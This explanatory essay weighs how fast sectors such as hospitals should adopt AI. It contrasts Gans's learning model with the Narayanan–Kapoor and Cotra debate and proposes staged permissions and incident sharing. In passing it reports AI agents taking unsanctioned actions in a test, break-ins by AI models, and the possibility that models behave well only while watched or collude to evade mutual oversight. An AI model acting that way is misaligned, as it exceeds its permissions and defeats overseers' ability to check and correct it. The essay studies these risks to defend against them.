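In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Joshua Gans (2024) assumes instead that regulators can discover whether AI is harmful only through its use, and that wider use makes discovery more likely. His model has two periods. As an invented example, suppose that adopting AI throughout a sector brings a benefit of 1 in each period, with a 28% chance that it also does damage of 4 in each. The expected damage is 1.12 per period, more than the benefit, so a regulator who could learn nothing would reject adoption.

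The table shows that learning changes the best policy. The figures in brackets are undiscounted expected values over both periods. The bottom row assumes that a test always reveals the harm within one period.

| How harm comes to light | If users can switch back | If users can't switch back |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | Adopt everywhere now (+0.60) | Start with about 43% of uses and expand if no harm appears (+0.03) |
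| Through tests, without use | Wait one period (+0.72) | Wait one period (+0.72) |

If users can switch back and the harm can only be discovered through use, the regulator accepts an expected loss of 0.12 in the first period for a 72% chance of gaining 1 in the second, because it would learn nothing by waiting. If a test can reveal the harm, the regulator can get the same information by testing while it waits, without the loss.

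The two models therefore differ in where they assume the information comes from. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that it arrives over time, regardless of how many sectors use the technology. They think people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, and they leave learning from use to future research. In both models, caution is more valuable when adoption is hard to undo.

Gans expects testing to work well where the test resembles real use, as with drugs and building materials, and less well where harm depends on how people react. Evidence from AI supports both expectations. AISI saw agents take unsanctioned actions during a test, but outsiders discovered the weaknesses of Epic's sepsis tool only after hospitals had installed it.

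Uneven adoption partly reconciles the two views. Software firms learn about agents by using them and can undo most mistakes, and Gans recommends moving quickly under those conditions. Hospitals can learn from the software firms by waiting, which is closer to what Acemoglu and Lensman assume. This works as long as the lessons apply to hospitals. If a fault appears only in clinical work, such as leaving an allergy out of a summary, some hospital has to be the first to discover it. It would be wise for that hospital to start small, because the mistake could kill a patient.

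### Does danger wait for diffusion?

If AI does harm mainly where people deploy it, sectors that adopt it slowly have time to prepare. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold this view in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. Their best argument is that AI has to perform well in less important work before organisations trust it with consequential decisions. They imagine a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owner would shut it down long before anyone gave it more power.

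They also think carelessness often hurts companies in the market. Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, outlasted its more aggressive rival Cruise, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They acknowledge that an AI system might behave well until it gains enough power to do harm, but consider this an engineering problem. Developers can examine the inside of a model and use other AI systems to look for deception.

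Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, challenged this view in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate with Narayanan published in April 2025. They agree that cautious professions will take a long time to automate. But Cotra objects that the first catastrophe could come from the fastest adopters, while the slowest determine when AI has changed every job.

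She worries most about AI companies that use their best systems almost entirely to develop better ones. They might release just enough products to keep investors interested, then a few years later bring the wider economy AI far more capable than anything the public had dealt with. The small early failures that Narayanan and Kapoor count on would have happened inside the companies, if at all. In the formula, H and W are almost the same for an AI laboratory, so it has no spare time however quickly it responds.

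Narayanan replies that this path is unlikely because AI has to learn much of what it needs from real work in organisations. Companies would therefore have to deploy their systems gradually, and society could build up an "immune system" against weak models before strong ones arrived. Cotra thinks practice in games and simulations might replace most of that experience. She suggests that a model with enough such training might learn a lawyer's job from 10,000 real examples instead of 10 million. She also doubts that people could rely on AI systems to keep each other in check, because misaligned systems might cooperate.

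Narayanan says it would count heavily toward changing his mind if AI learned a practical skill, such as planning a wedding or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client, mostly in a laboratory. So would evidence from inside AI companies that AI was leading teams, handling purchases and moving large sums of money.

The records from 2026 meet part of that test, because the laboratories have adopted AI as early and heavily as Cotra expected. There is less evidence that they have handed over control. AI does most of the coding at Anthropic, but the published data don't show it running teams or budgets there, and in the Claude Code logs people still made most of the decisions about what to do.

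This year's incidents are harder to fit into the Knight essay's account. The attack on Hugging Face and the break-ins by Anthropic's models affected organisations whether or not they had adopted agents themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that giving an agent internet access is already a form of deployment, and that strong computer security protects against attacks whatever the agent's aims. That is reasonable, but it means deployment can begin inside a laboratory, in which case slow adoption elsewhere gives the victims no extra time.

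Their point about trust also has exceptions, such as hospitals' use of Epic's sepsis tool and lawyers' early reliance on ChatGPT. But the known incidents did limited damage, and even a sudden advance in a laboratory wouldn't automatically give AI control of drug orders or power grids. Slow diffusion therefore gives a sector time to prepare for failures by its own AI systems, but little protection from systems that reach it over the internet.

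### What lengthens the time

Granting an AI agent permissions in stages can delay the most dangerous uses without stopping the rest. A hospital might let an agent read records, then draft orders, then make changes that staff can undo, and only later act alone. Staff would see how it behaved at each stage before letting it do anything riskier. Bernardi and colleagues recommend that developers release new models in stages for a similar reason.

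Moving up a stage should take a lot of evidence. By the rule of three, a hospital needs 30,000 actions without a serious failure to be 95% confident that such failures happen less than once in 10,000 actions. At 1,000 actions a week, that takes 30 weeks. Ten hospitals that pooled their records could reach 30,000 in three weeks, provided they used the same model in similar ways.

A model that behaves well only while people are watching could pass every stage. A hospital therefore also needs limits that don't depend on the model's good behaviour, such as maximum doses and automatic stops. The Knight essay favours measures like these over human approval of every action. It warns that constant approval tends to become a formality or lose out to a cheaper, less safe alternative.

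Sectors can detect problems sooner if they share incident reports. In the example at the start, hospitals would be one month late instead of six if they recognised the warning after one month. They would need to know which version of the model was involved, what it had permission to do and how many actions it had taken. A system that collects reports only from hospitals would miss the software incident. Some of the earliest warnings are likely to come from AI companies' use of their own models, and Cotra and Narayanan both support more transparency about that use.

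Agreeing on a response in advance could save even more time. Hospitals might decide now which kinds of incident would lead them to suspend an agent and who could give the order. If this cut the time needed to agree from 18 months to six, they would have six months to spare even with slow detection.

Trials before high-stakes use can reveal faults that don't appear in software work. Bernardi and colleagues compare these trials to the ones new drugs must pass. But a drug stays the same during its trial, while an AI model might be three generations old by the end of an 18-month trial. Hospitals would have to keep using the version that passed, or regulators would need a quicker test for updates.

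### The cost of delay

Waiting can also lead to deaths. Suppose a diagnostic system would prevent 1,000 deaths a year, and a one-year trial could catch a flaw that would otherwise kill 10,000 people. If there is a 5% chance of such a flaw, the trial prevents 500 deaths on average, but the delay leads to 1,000. If the chance is 20%, the trial prevents 2,000. The trial is worthwhile only if the chance is above 10%, and people may disagree widely about the chance before the trial begins. Limited use during the trial would prevent some of the deaths caused by waiting, but it would carry some risk.

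Even the prospect of stricter rules can discourage useful work. Gans cites Galasso and Luo's finding that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% when it seemed product liability might expand. People may also turn to worse alternatives while they wait. The Knight essay notes that governments have been slow to offer AI help with taxes and benefits, so people ask general chatbots instead. A doctor who can't get an approved diagnostic tool may also turn to a general chatbot.

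Delay in adopting AI for computer security helps attackers, who can expect open models to match today's best closed ones at hacking within several months. A hospital should therefore decide how fast to adopt AI for each task separately. It can wait before letting an agent change drug orders, but it should start using AI to find weaknesses in its own network as soon as it can.
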